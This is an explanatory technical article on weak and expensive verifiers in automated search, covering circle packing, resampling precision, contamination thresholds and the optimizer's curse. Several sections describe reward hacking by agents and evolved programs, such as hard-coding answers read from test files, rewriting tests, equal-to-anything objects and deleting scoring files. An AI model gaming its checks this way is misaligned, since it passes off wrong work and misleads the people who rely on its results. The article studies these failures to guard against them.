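# Weak and expensive verifiers in automated search: reward hacking, the cost of checking, and remedies

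## How automated search depends on its verifier

Automated search solves a problem by generating many possible answers, called candidates, and testing them by machine. A candidate may be a program, a proof, a design or a number. A verifier accepts, rejects or scores each one. In a search loop, these results also guide what the system tries next, and the loop can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks at the output. Researchers in evolutionary computation have used this method for decades, generating candidates by random mutation. Since about 2023, large language models have often generated them instead.

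The people who start a search have a true objective, such as a faster program that still gives the right output. The search loop has only the verifier's score, called the proxy score, and it keeps whatever raises that score. Where the proxy differs from the objective, a longer search has more chances to find candidates that score well but don't meet the objective.

### One loop, step by step

A standard small example is to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A packing is a list of 26 triples (xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ), giving each circle a centre and a radius. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) sets out the conditions a verifier must check:

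- Every circle lies inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ.
- Every radius is positive.
- No two circles overlap: for each of the 325 pairs, the centres are at least rᵢ + rⱼ apart.

A packing that passes the verifier scores the sum of its radii. Without the overlap test, 26 copies of one circle of radius ½ would score 13, and without the boundary test as well, the score would have no upper limit. A valid packing can score at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88, because the circles' areas add up to at most 1, so π∑rᵢ² ≤ 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ∑rᵢ ≤ √(26/π). A score of 3 therefore proves that a faulty verifier accepted an invalid packing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports scores above 10¹⁰ in runs that did not screen for such packings.

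A tutorial from Google Cloud runs the task on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs. The candidate there is a short program that returns a packing. The starting program puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring and sixteen in an outer ring, and leaves the last in a corner. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent. The system draws an earlier program from a database, with a preference for high scores.
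2. Generate. A language model receives the parent's code and score, usually with a few other programs for inspiration, and returns an edit.
3. Check. The evaluator runs the edited program, tests the packing and adds up the radii. An illegal packing scores minus infinity, and a note on what went wrong goes into later prompts.
4. Store. The new program enters the database with its result.
5. Repeat.

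Early candidates in the tutorial score between 0.8 and 1.0. With far more search, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635.

The language model can edit only the packing code, so it cannot change the evaluator. Bérczi (2026) explains in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* that edits to this code change the search strategy, whereas changing the harness (the fixed code that runs and scores candidates) would alter the meaning of the experiment.

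Small differences between harnesses can change the problem being solved without anyone noticing. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) notes that OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, lets circles overlap by up to 10⁻⁶, while AlphaEvolve's own check allows no overlap. Using the looser check, ThetaEvolve packed 26 circles with radii summing to 2.63598308, about 0.00012 more than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276. Shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁶ removes any overlap and lowers the sum by only 0.000026, so the record stands. If the tolerance had been ten times looser, the same correction would have exceeded the lead.

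### Where the verifier sits in four kinds of search

The simplest kind of automated search is resampling, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, so if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the error affects only that answer.

Evolutionary program search uses the verifier's scores to pick parents. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines, drew millions of samples from a language model, and needed checks that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues say this makes it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours checking one candidate. In both systems, a wrong candidate with a high score becomes a parent and its descendants inherit the fault, so faulty candidates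 build up in the pool (contamination).

Such a search also optimizes against its scoring rule more than the number of programs suggests. In the "search mode" used for most constructions in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each evolved program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds. It may try millions of constructions in that time, and its score is that of the best one it finds.

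Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model's own parameters, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Wang and colleagues did this inside an evolutionary loop. The reward for a legal circle packing was the sum of its radii. An illegal packing received −0.1, a program that produced no solution −0.2, an unchanged program −0.3, and a reply without any edit −0.4. The trained model also made faster progress on problems outside its training, which helps when the verifier is sound. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a model trained against an imperfect verifier learns to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

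Coding agents are language models that use tools to read a codebase, run the tests, look at the errors and revise. An agent may check one candidate many times before submitting it. The tests are often files in the agent's workspace that it can open and sometimes edit. A model that returns a single block of code for someone else to run interacts much less with its verifier.

### What verifiers guarantee and what they cost

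A verifier can accept a wrong candidate (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Stroebl and colleagues regard false negatives as the lesser problem, since one can draw more samples until the verifier accepts a correct answer. That holds when sampling and checking take little time and money.

Proof checkers such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, though the statement may not express what its author meant. Running the checker takes little compute, but writing a proof it can check may take a great deal of work. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, a second AI system proved the formula for the size of a set, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the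 proof used elliptic curves, translating it into Lean was not feasible in 2025, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

An exact certificate offers similar assurance for numerical work. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns ω, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on a GPU and returned a bound on ω computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. A separate step then converted the solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a conservative bound. Exactness sometimes takes almost no extra work. For schemes that multiply small matrices, Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry to an integer or half-integer before checking the scheme.

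Test suites are weaker verifiers because they establish only that a program behaves properly on the chosen inputs. They usually run in seconds, which is why so much search over code relies on them. Finding what a suite misses requires a held-out check, a test that the search cannot see and does not optimise against. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding tasks, and ran them on the much larger hidden suite of HumanEval+. Some failed, and weaker models produced such failures at higher rates.

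A timing harness measures how fast a program runs, but it doesn't check whether the output is correct, and its measurements vary with the machine's other workload. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* therefore puts performance measurement last, after a syntax and safety check and functional tests. In this kind of sequence, called an evaluation cascade, checks run from least to most resource-intensive, and a candidate must pass each one to reach the next.

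Simulators can stand in for chips, robots or chemical reactions, but they are only as accurate as their model of the world, and a run may take hours. Physical experiments measure the real system, but they are slow and their measurements are noisy. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Learned judges, usually language models asked to grade an answer, cost much less to run. They can score qualities that nobody knows how to code, such as the simplicity of a program, but their scores are not guaranteed to be correct. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable calls to cheap models among the weak points that their searches exploited.

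### Three ways to pass without succeeding

Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In automated search, raising the proxy score without achieving the true objective is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. Writers often use these terms for three different things.

An accidental false positive is a wrong candidate that happens to pass because the check is incomplete. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the verifier tests it at a thousand points. A function that dips below zero only between two of those points will pass. Georgiev and colleagues encountered such loopholes when they replaced global conditions with checks at discrete points.

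A brittle solution passes the visible checks but fails under conditions they did not cover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents whose patches branch on the names of test files, sample inputs or expected strings. In the extreme case, the agent opens the file of test cases and writes code that returns the listed answers without computing anything.

In evaluator tampering, an agent interferes with how its work is measured. It may rewrite a test or the test's expected output. It may also leave the tests alone and corrupt the comparison, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a closely related problem that mathematicians have encountered with AlphaEvolve, in which programs return an unexpected type of data that the scoring function turns into a high score.

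These categories are hard to separate, and studies define them differently. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms a hack only if a detector finds one of three known tricks in the code and the submission passes a leaky evaluator but fails a strict one. It requires both kinds of evidence because suspicious code may never run or may sit beside a correct solution, and a program can fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) instead defines hacking by the agent's actions, so editing the test files counts even if the answer is correct, but only reading them does not. The first rule misses new tricks and the second includes harmless edits, so hacking rates from the two studies are not comparable.

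Selection alone can produce false positives and brittle solutions without any intent to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from systems that had no language model. GenProg, a program that repairs software by mutating it, scored its mutants by the number of tests they passed. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In other experiments, the score depended on target outputs kept in text files. One mutant deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that mutant and its rivals. Even random mutation can therefore lead to tampering, and agents that can read the scoring code and reason about it have a more direct route.

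### Error and expense

A verifier can make a search fail by being wrong or by being slow. If it accepts wrong candidates, the loop keeps them and may build on them. If it is accurate but slow, the loop uses up its budget on a few candidates and may never reach a good one. Circle packing mostly avoids both problems because a complete check takes a few hundred comparisons, but few problems of practical interest are so easy to check.

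Reducing a verifier's error usually requires more work per check, such as running more tests, using a finer grid or simulating for longer. To stop programs from exploiting arbitrary labels in a problem, Bérczi scored each program on several randomly relabelled copies of the problem and kept roughly the worst score. Using five copies, for example, requires five times as much evaluation.

The usual way to reduce checking time is to use a surrogate, a faster approximate verifier that replaces the full check for most candidates, but a surrogate accepts some wrong candidates that the full check would reject. If a team has 1,000 machine-hours and a full check takes five hours, it can try 200 candidates. With a one-minute surrogate it can try 60,000, but if nearly all of them are wrong and one wrong candidate in 10,000 passes, the search accepts about six false successes. A full check at the end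 would expose them, but by then the search may have spent most of its rounds generating new candidates from them.

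## Pass-or-fail verifiers: why more attempts do not make accepted answers more reliable

A pass-or-fail verifier reports only whether it accepts a candidate. Unit tests usually work this way, and so does a script that compares a final answer with a known one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong candidates, the chance that an accepted one is correct depends as much on how often the generator is right as on the verifier's error rates.

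### From error rates to reliability

Take one task and one generator, and let

- p be the share of generated candidates that are correct,
- a be the true-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate,
- b be the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

Each attempt has probability pa of producing a correct candidate that passes, and probability (1 − p)b of producing a wrong one that passes. The precision, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is therefore

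precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to see with odds. A candidate's odds of being correct are p to 1 − p before the check, and passing the check multiplies them by a/b, whatever the task.

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct candidate (a = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05), so that a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 20. On an easy task, where the generator is right 20% of the time, the odds go from 1:4 to 5:1, and an accepted answer is correct 83% of the time. With the same verifier on a hard task, where the generator is right 1% of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, and an accepted answer is correct only 17% of the time.

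Because only the ratio a/b matters, halving the true-positive rate lowers precision as much as doubling the false-positive rate. Drawing more samples makes up for false negatives only if the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate (b = 0). Otherwise, each time the verifier rejects a correct answer, sampling continues and the verifier may accept a wrong answer before it accepts a correct one.

Suppose the system retries until an answer passes. Each attempt passes with probability s = pa + (1 − p)b, so the first k − 1 attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^(k−1). The first answer to pass is then a correct one at attempt k with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · pa, and a wrong one at attempt k with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · (1 − p)b. The common factor cancels when we calculate precision, which is therefore pa/s at attempt 1,000 just as at attempt 1. More attempts raise the chance that the system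 returns an answer without making that answer more likely to be correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, puts the two effects into one formula, as part of a method for dividing compute between sampling and verifying. After N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

S(N) = (pa/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

which is the precision times the chance that anything has passed. It rises with N and levels off at the precision. On the hard task above, 100 attempts with a perfect verifier would succeed 63% of the time, and unlimited attempts would always succeed. With the 5% false-positive rate, success can never exceed 17%.

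The ceiling matters less when the number of attempts is small. Iyengar proves that the loss after N attempts, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong candidate, is at most N times the average false-positive rate. If a verifier accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point, which most users would not notice. Over 1,000 attempts, the bound rises to 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

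### Why a mixed batch gets worse

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and the system usually cannot distinguish them. Suppose it is given 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones of the kinds above, and stops working on each task as soon as a candidate passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
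| 1 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 5 | 666 | 344 | 66% |
| 7 | 770 | 433 | 64% |
| 10 | 857 | 537 | 61% |
| 20 | 949 | 754 | 56% |
| No limit | 1,001 | 999 | 50% |

With unlimited retries, the system solves nearly five times as many tasks as with a single attempt, but it also accepts eleven times as many wrong answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, stays the same for each task. Easy tasks pass early and drop out, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is much less likely to be correct. Hard tasks supply a fifth of the accepted answers after one attempt and half by the end.

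Actual difficulty varies even more than this. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, helps less than one might hope because it often fails on the same problems. The two models' solve rates have a correlation of 0.80.

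The number of attempts a task needed is therefore evidence about whether its accepted answer is correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical problems. They grouped problems by how many samples the model needed before an answer first passed an automatic verifier, drew accepted answers at random from each group and asked human experts to regrade them. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models given the same job found far fewer errors. In the group with the most attempts, one flagged 24% of answers and the other 13%, so a team relying on either model would have missed at least half of the errors the experts found.

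False positives can also help when many tasks share one budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a method that stays with each problem until an answer passes. At intermediate budgets, the method solved more problems with a verifier that had some false positives than with one that had none, because it moved on from hard problems sooner. A limit on attempts per task has the same effect without adding wrong answers to the output.

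### The ceiling on weaker models

Much of the case for heavy resampling comes from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt, so a cheap model with enough attempts seemed able to outperform an expensive one.

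Brown and colleagues argued that where an automatic verifier exists, gains in coverage turn directly into gains in performance. That holds for the Lean proofs in their study. But for code, they used each benchmark's own tests to decide whether a sample was correct, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. They found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky test suites, which could pass and fail the same program on different runs, though leaving those problems out gave similar results. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems failed some solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct.

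Majority votes and learned reward models often failed to pick a correct answer even when the samples contained one. As the number of samples per MATH problem increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

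Stroebl and colleagues measured the gap for code by applying the held-out check described earlier to HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the extended test suite (HumanEval+ or MBPP+). For most models they had 200 samples per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

From these samples, Stroebl and colleagues estimated how often each model's answers were correct when they passed the tests, which is the best accuracy the model could reach with unlimited attempts. If a strong model is right more often on its first try than a weak model is after passing the tests, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. By this estimate, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. The pattern held on both benchmarks and across several families of models.

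The tests missed ordinary errors. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also rounds every number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs mishandled an empty input or ran too slowly on large ones. Much of the relationship between a model's strength and its reliability came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the relationship was steeper on those tasks.

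Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models produce more false positives because they understand the tasks less well. A simpler explanation is that weaker models are right less often. By the formula, this lower p makes their accepted answers less reliable, even if their wrong answers are no more likely to pass the verifier.

Later work suggests that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the verifier. Iyengar reports that the verifier's false-positive rate rises with the generator's capability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, and presents this as a replication of the 2024 result. But the two works define this rate differently. Iyengar uses the share of wrong candidates that pass, which is b here, while Stroebl and colleagues used the share of passing candidates that are wrong, which falls as models improve. The first share can rise while the second falls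 because stronger models produce fewer wrong candidates. If a weak model is right half the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, then 83% of its accepted programs are correct (taking a = 1). If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 40% of its wrong programs pass, 96% are correct.

For verifiers that score answers and accept any above a threshold, Iyengar attributes the rise in b to how the threshold is calibrated. An error rate measured on one model's output may therefore not hold for the next model, so a team that upgrades its generator should measure b again.

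### When to stop trying

So far a wrong answer has cost no more than no answer. In practice an accepted bug may reach users, and a false result may waste a month of someone's work. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an accepted wrong answer cost c, and no answer be worth 0. Assume for now that computing is free. One more attempt at a task then has the expected value

pa − c(1 − p)b.

For a single task with known p, this value is the same for every attempt, so the system should either keep trying until something passes or never start. In the running example, the easy task is worth attempting when c is below 5, and the hard one only when c is below about 0.2.

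When the system cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones, the best policy is to set a finite limit on attempts. With c = 1, each attempt at an easy task gains 0.16 on average, and each attempt at a hard one loses 0.04. Each round removes 24% of the remaining easy tasks and only 6% of the hard ones, so the share of hard tasks grows. After seven rounds, 146 easy tasks and 651 hard ones are left. An eighth attempt at all of them would gain about 23 on the easy tasks and lose about 26 on the hard ones, so the system should stop at seven. The total gain is about 120 after one round, 337 after seven, and 3 with unlimited rounds.

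The best limit is twelve attempts if the harm from a wrong answer is half the benefit of a correct one, and two if the harm is twice the benefit. If the harm is more than about 2.35 times the benefit, the system should not attempt the batch at all.

Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real samples. For each HumanEval task, they shuffled a model's 200 programs 1,000 times, took the first to pass within K attempts, and counted it as a gain if it was correct and a loss if it was a false positive. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct answer, the best K was five or lower for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across their settings, the best K was often below ten, and it fell to zero when the penalty was high enough.

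Their explanation is again the mixture of easy and hard tasks, here more sharply divided. In a two-type model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One failed attempt cuts the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second cuts it to 3%. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt is the first to lower the expected value.

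Errors rose much more slowly with K for the Code Llama and Command families than for the other models, and the best number of attempts was far higher, especially when false positives did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. These models may solve even their easier tasks only some of the time, so those tasks take longer to leave the pool. How quickly the easy tasks leave also explains why the limit is seven in the running example but two in the fitted model.

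The specific numbers are now dated. They describe 2024 models on short exercises, with human-written tests that are assumed never to reject a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues also did not measure how much harm a false positive does in any real deployment. But the argument for a finite limit requires only tasks of unequal difficulty, a verifier with some false positives, and errors harmful enough that the hardest tasks are not worth attempting.

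### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual automatic check compares a final answer with a reference. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often answers that pass this check come from faulty derivations. Human annotators read the solutions step by step and marked those with missing steps, invalid logic, miscalculations or misread concepts as false positives, ignoring harmless slips. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described in seven steps how to solve a competition problem, then stated the correct answer without calculating anything.

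The annotators checked several ways of using extra compute, with up to 256 samples per problem. Accuracy generally rose with more samples by both the automatic and the manual count, but the gap between the two counts persisted. The share of false positives was higher on harder benchmarks, and higher for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a general one with 70 billion.

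Coverage fell the most, because it counts a problem as solved if any sample has the right final answer, even by a lucky guess. Better selection therefore had much less room to improve results than it appeared from the automatic figures. On easier, grade-school problems, by contrast, Brown and colleagues had graded 105 derivations behind correct answers and found more than 90% of them sound.

These errors matter to someone who wants a proof or plans to train a model on the derivations, but not to someone who needs only the number. The hand-checked sets were small (about 100 problems each), and Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. The error rates they found should therefore not be applied to current systems.

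### Checking the same answer again

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of one answer, which can make a verifier more reliable, from sampling different answers, which is only a way of searching. Independent checks are hard to get. A deterministic test suite returns the same verdict every time, so rerunning it adds nothing. Language-model judges do vary, but they tend to accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

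With errors this correlated, a majority vote can lower precision. Suppose a judge accepts a third of wrong answers 80% of the time, because they are plausible, and never accepts the rest. A single judge then accepts 27% of all wrong answers, while a large panel voting by majority accepts all of the plausible ones, or 33% of the total. If a single judge accepts any correct answer 90% of the time, the panel accepts nearly all correct answers. Voting therefore multiplies true acceptances by 1.11 and false ones by 1.25, so when half the candidates are correct, precision falls from 77% to 75%.

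Iyengar proves that, with many candidates per task, extra votes lower the achievable precision exactly when they raise the false-positive rate by a larger factor than the true-positive rate. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a team has to measure the effect for its own judges and tasks.

### Why a growing collection needs a stricter verifier

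Many searches look for a collection of new things, such as theorems, molecules or algorithms, instead of one answer per task. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop that generates candidates, keeps those that pass and feeds them back into the generator. Its contamination result applies the calculation above to a search whose easy discoveries run out.

At any point in the search, a generated candidate is valid and new with probability M, valid but already in the collection with probability A, or invalid with probability U, where M + A + U = 1. As the search finds more valid candidates, probability moves from M to A, because the generator keeps producing candidates it has already found.

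In a batch of N candidates, a particular undiscovered item that the generator produces with probability q enters the collection with probability 1 − (1 − aq)^N. If each such item is rare, this is close to Naq. Adding up over all undiscovered items gives about NaM new valid entries. The same batch adds NbU invalid entries on average. The invalid share of what the batch adds is therefore

bU / (aM + bU).

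To keep this share below a limit f, multiply out and collect the terms in b, which gives

b ≤ aMf / (U(1 − f)).

The right-hand side is the contamination threshold, the highest tolerable false-positive rate for the search. It is proportional to M, so it shrinks as new discoveries become rarer.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates, 90% of the generator's output is invalid, and the team will tolerate up to 10% of additions being invalid. While 9% of the output is new and valid (M = 0.09), the false-positive rate can be as high as 1%. Once new valid output falls to 0.09% (M = 0.0009), the limit drops to 0.01%. The generator still produces valid candidates 10% of the time, but almost all of them are repeats. If the false-positive rate stays at 1%, about 92% of new additions are now invalid.

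Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team needs to test the verifier on about 300 candidates known to be wrong and have it reject all of them. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the team needs about 30,000. A verifier can easily reject every wrong candidate in testing and still be too weak for the late stages of a search.

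The threshold assumes that candidates within a batch are independent draws from one distribution, and that the verifier's decisions are independent given the candidates. It also assumes that all undiscovered valid items have the same chance of acceptance, and that each is rare enough that it is seldom found twice in a batch. Avestimehr and colleagues let the rates change between batches, but they acknowledge that the model does not capture correlated errors.

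Correlation makes false acceptances cluster but does not change their average number. If one loophole accounts for most of them, many batches will have none, and then one will contain hundreds of variations on the same trick. A small pilot will probably miss the loophole, so the measured false-positive rate will be near zero. Removing exact duplicates helps only if the generator repeats outputs word for word.

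The assumption that the error rate b stays fixed is also doubtful over a long search. If stronger generators make more convincing mistakes, as the results on code suggest, b will rise as the generator improves, while the tolerable error rate falls.

In most of the systems that matter now, attempts are not independent. A coding agent reads the error message from one attempt before making the next. That can raise p, because the agent fixes real bugs, or raise b, because it learns what the tests check, and the formula doesn't determine which effect will be larger. Evolutionary search and retraining also build later candidates on accepted ones, including their mistakes. Precision can therefore change from one attempt to the next, and a single false positive can lower it for all later attempts.

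## Numerical scores: why the top candidate is overrated and how errors spread

A pass-or-fail verifier doesn't rank the candidates it accepts. Evolutionary program search and reinforcement learning usually need a numerical score, such as a running time or a sum of radii, to rank candidates and build on the best. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, and the more candidates a search compares, the larger the biggest overestimate tends to be.

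### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. For example, if three projects are each worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. This happens because the project with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error.

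The shortfall shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then selected more often. A flaw in the original article's simulation made this reduction look larger than it is. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an average shortfall of 0.54, instead of the original 0.22, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart.

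In a search, candidates vary in true value and the verifier adds an error to each. Let the score be S = V + E, where the value V and the error E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have variance 2. The highest of N standard normal draws averages 1.54 for N = 10 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, so the top score averages √2 times as much, or 2.2 and 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for what a candidate with score s is worth. In this case it reduces to

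E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = s/2.

The top-scoring candidate out of 10 therefore has a true value of about 1.1, and the top-scoring one out of 1,000 about 2.3. The overestimate also grows from 1.1 to 2.3, but more search still helps because the true value rises.

The noise does waste effort, since an error-free verifier would find a candidate worth 2.3 among only about 55. If generating candidates takes no time, an exact check is therefore better unless it takes more than about 18 times as long as the noisy one.

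Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, which here means halving every score. This corrects the forecast, and it can change the winner only if the errors have different variances. For example, a candidate that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2, so it loses to one that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.1, which has an expected value of 2.7.

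*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

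Most of the rewrites did harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them, depending on the setting, improved on the version they would replace. Bad proposals make the curse worse. Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. About 16% of the changes will still look like improvements, with an average measured gain of about 0.5e.

### When a few errors are enormous

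More search kept helping in the normal case because very large errors are so rare. A normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws and exceeds 8 about once in 1.6 quadrillion. A candidate that scores 8 therefore most likely has a value of about 4 and an error of about 4.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 4 once in 64 draws and 8 once in 512. With such errors, a candidate that scores 8 most likely has an ordinary value and a very large error, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality.

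A bug in a scoring program can give the scores a heavy-tailed error distribution. Ordinary measurement error is the sum of many small influences, so it is huge only when most of them push the same way. A single trigger is enough to set off a bug, and the size of the resulting error doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is. If the scorer doesn't test for overlaps and boundary violations, a circle-packing program can return radii that add up to ten billion as easily as radii that add up to 3.

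The next table adds such a bug to the normal model. One candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, receives an enormous score unrelated to its true value.

| Candidates compared | Top score without the bug | True value of the winner without the bug | True value of the winner with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

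With the bug, the search does best at about 130 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the winner has almost certainly triggered the bug and is no better than a random pick. Real exploits are often worse than a random pick. For example, a packing with overlapping circles has no value.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the true value of the top-scoring candidate changes as the number of candidates grows, assuming that true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the best possible value. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavier tails, it falls back to the average.

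A short trial may not reveal which case applies. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect affecting only the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates has little effect until the search compares about 1/δ candidates. In their simulations, some heavy-tailed errors reduced the winner's value well before 512 candidates. With slightly lighter tails, the winner's value was still rising at 512, although the theory guarantees an eventual decline. In the example with the bug, nine out of ten trials of 100 candidates would show nothing wrong.

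### Unlimited reward for almost no change

Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, in the hope that the reward stays accurate near the original. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = ∑ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the new distribution of outputs P equals the original one Q. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true value plus error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some models earn as much of it as one likes while staying as close to the original as one likes.

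The proof constructs such a model by taking all the outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t. These outputs alone contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

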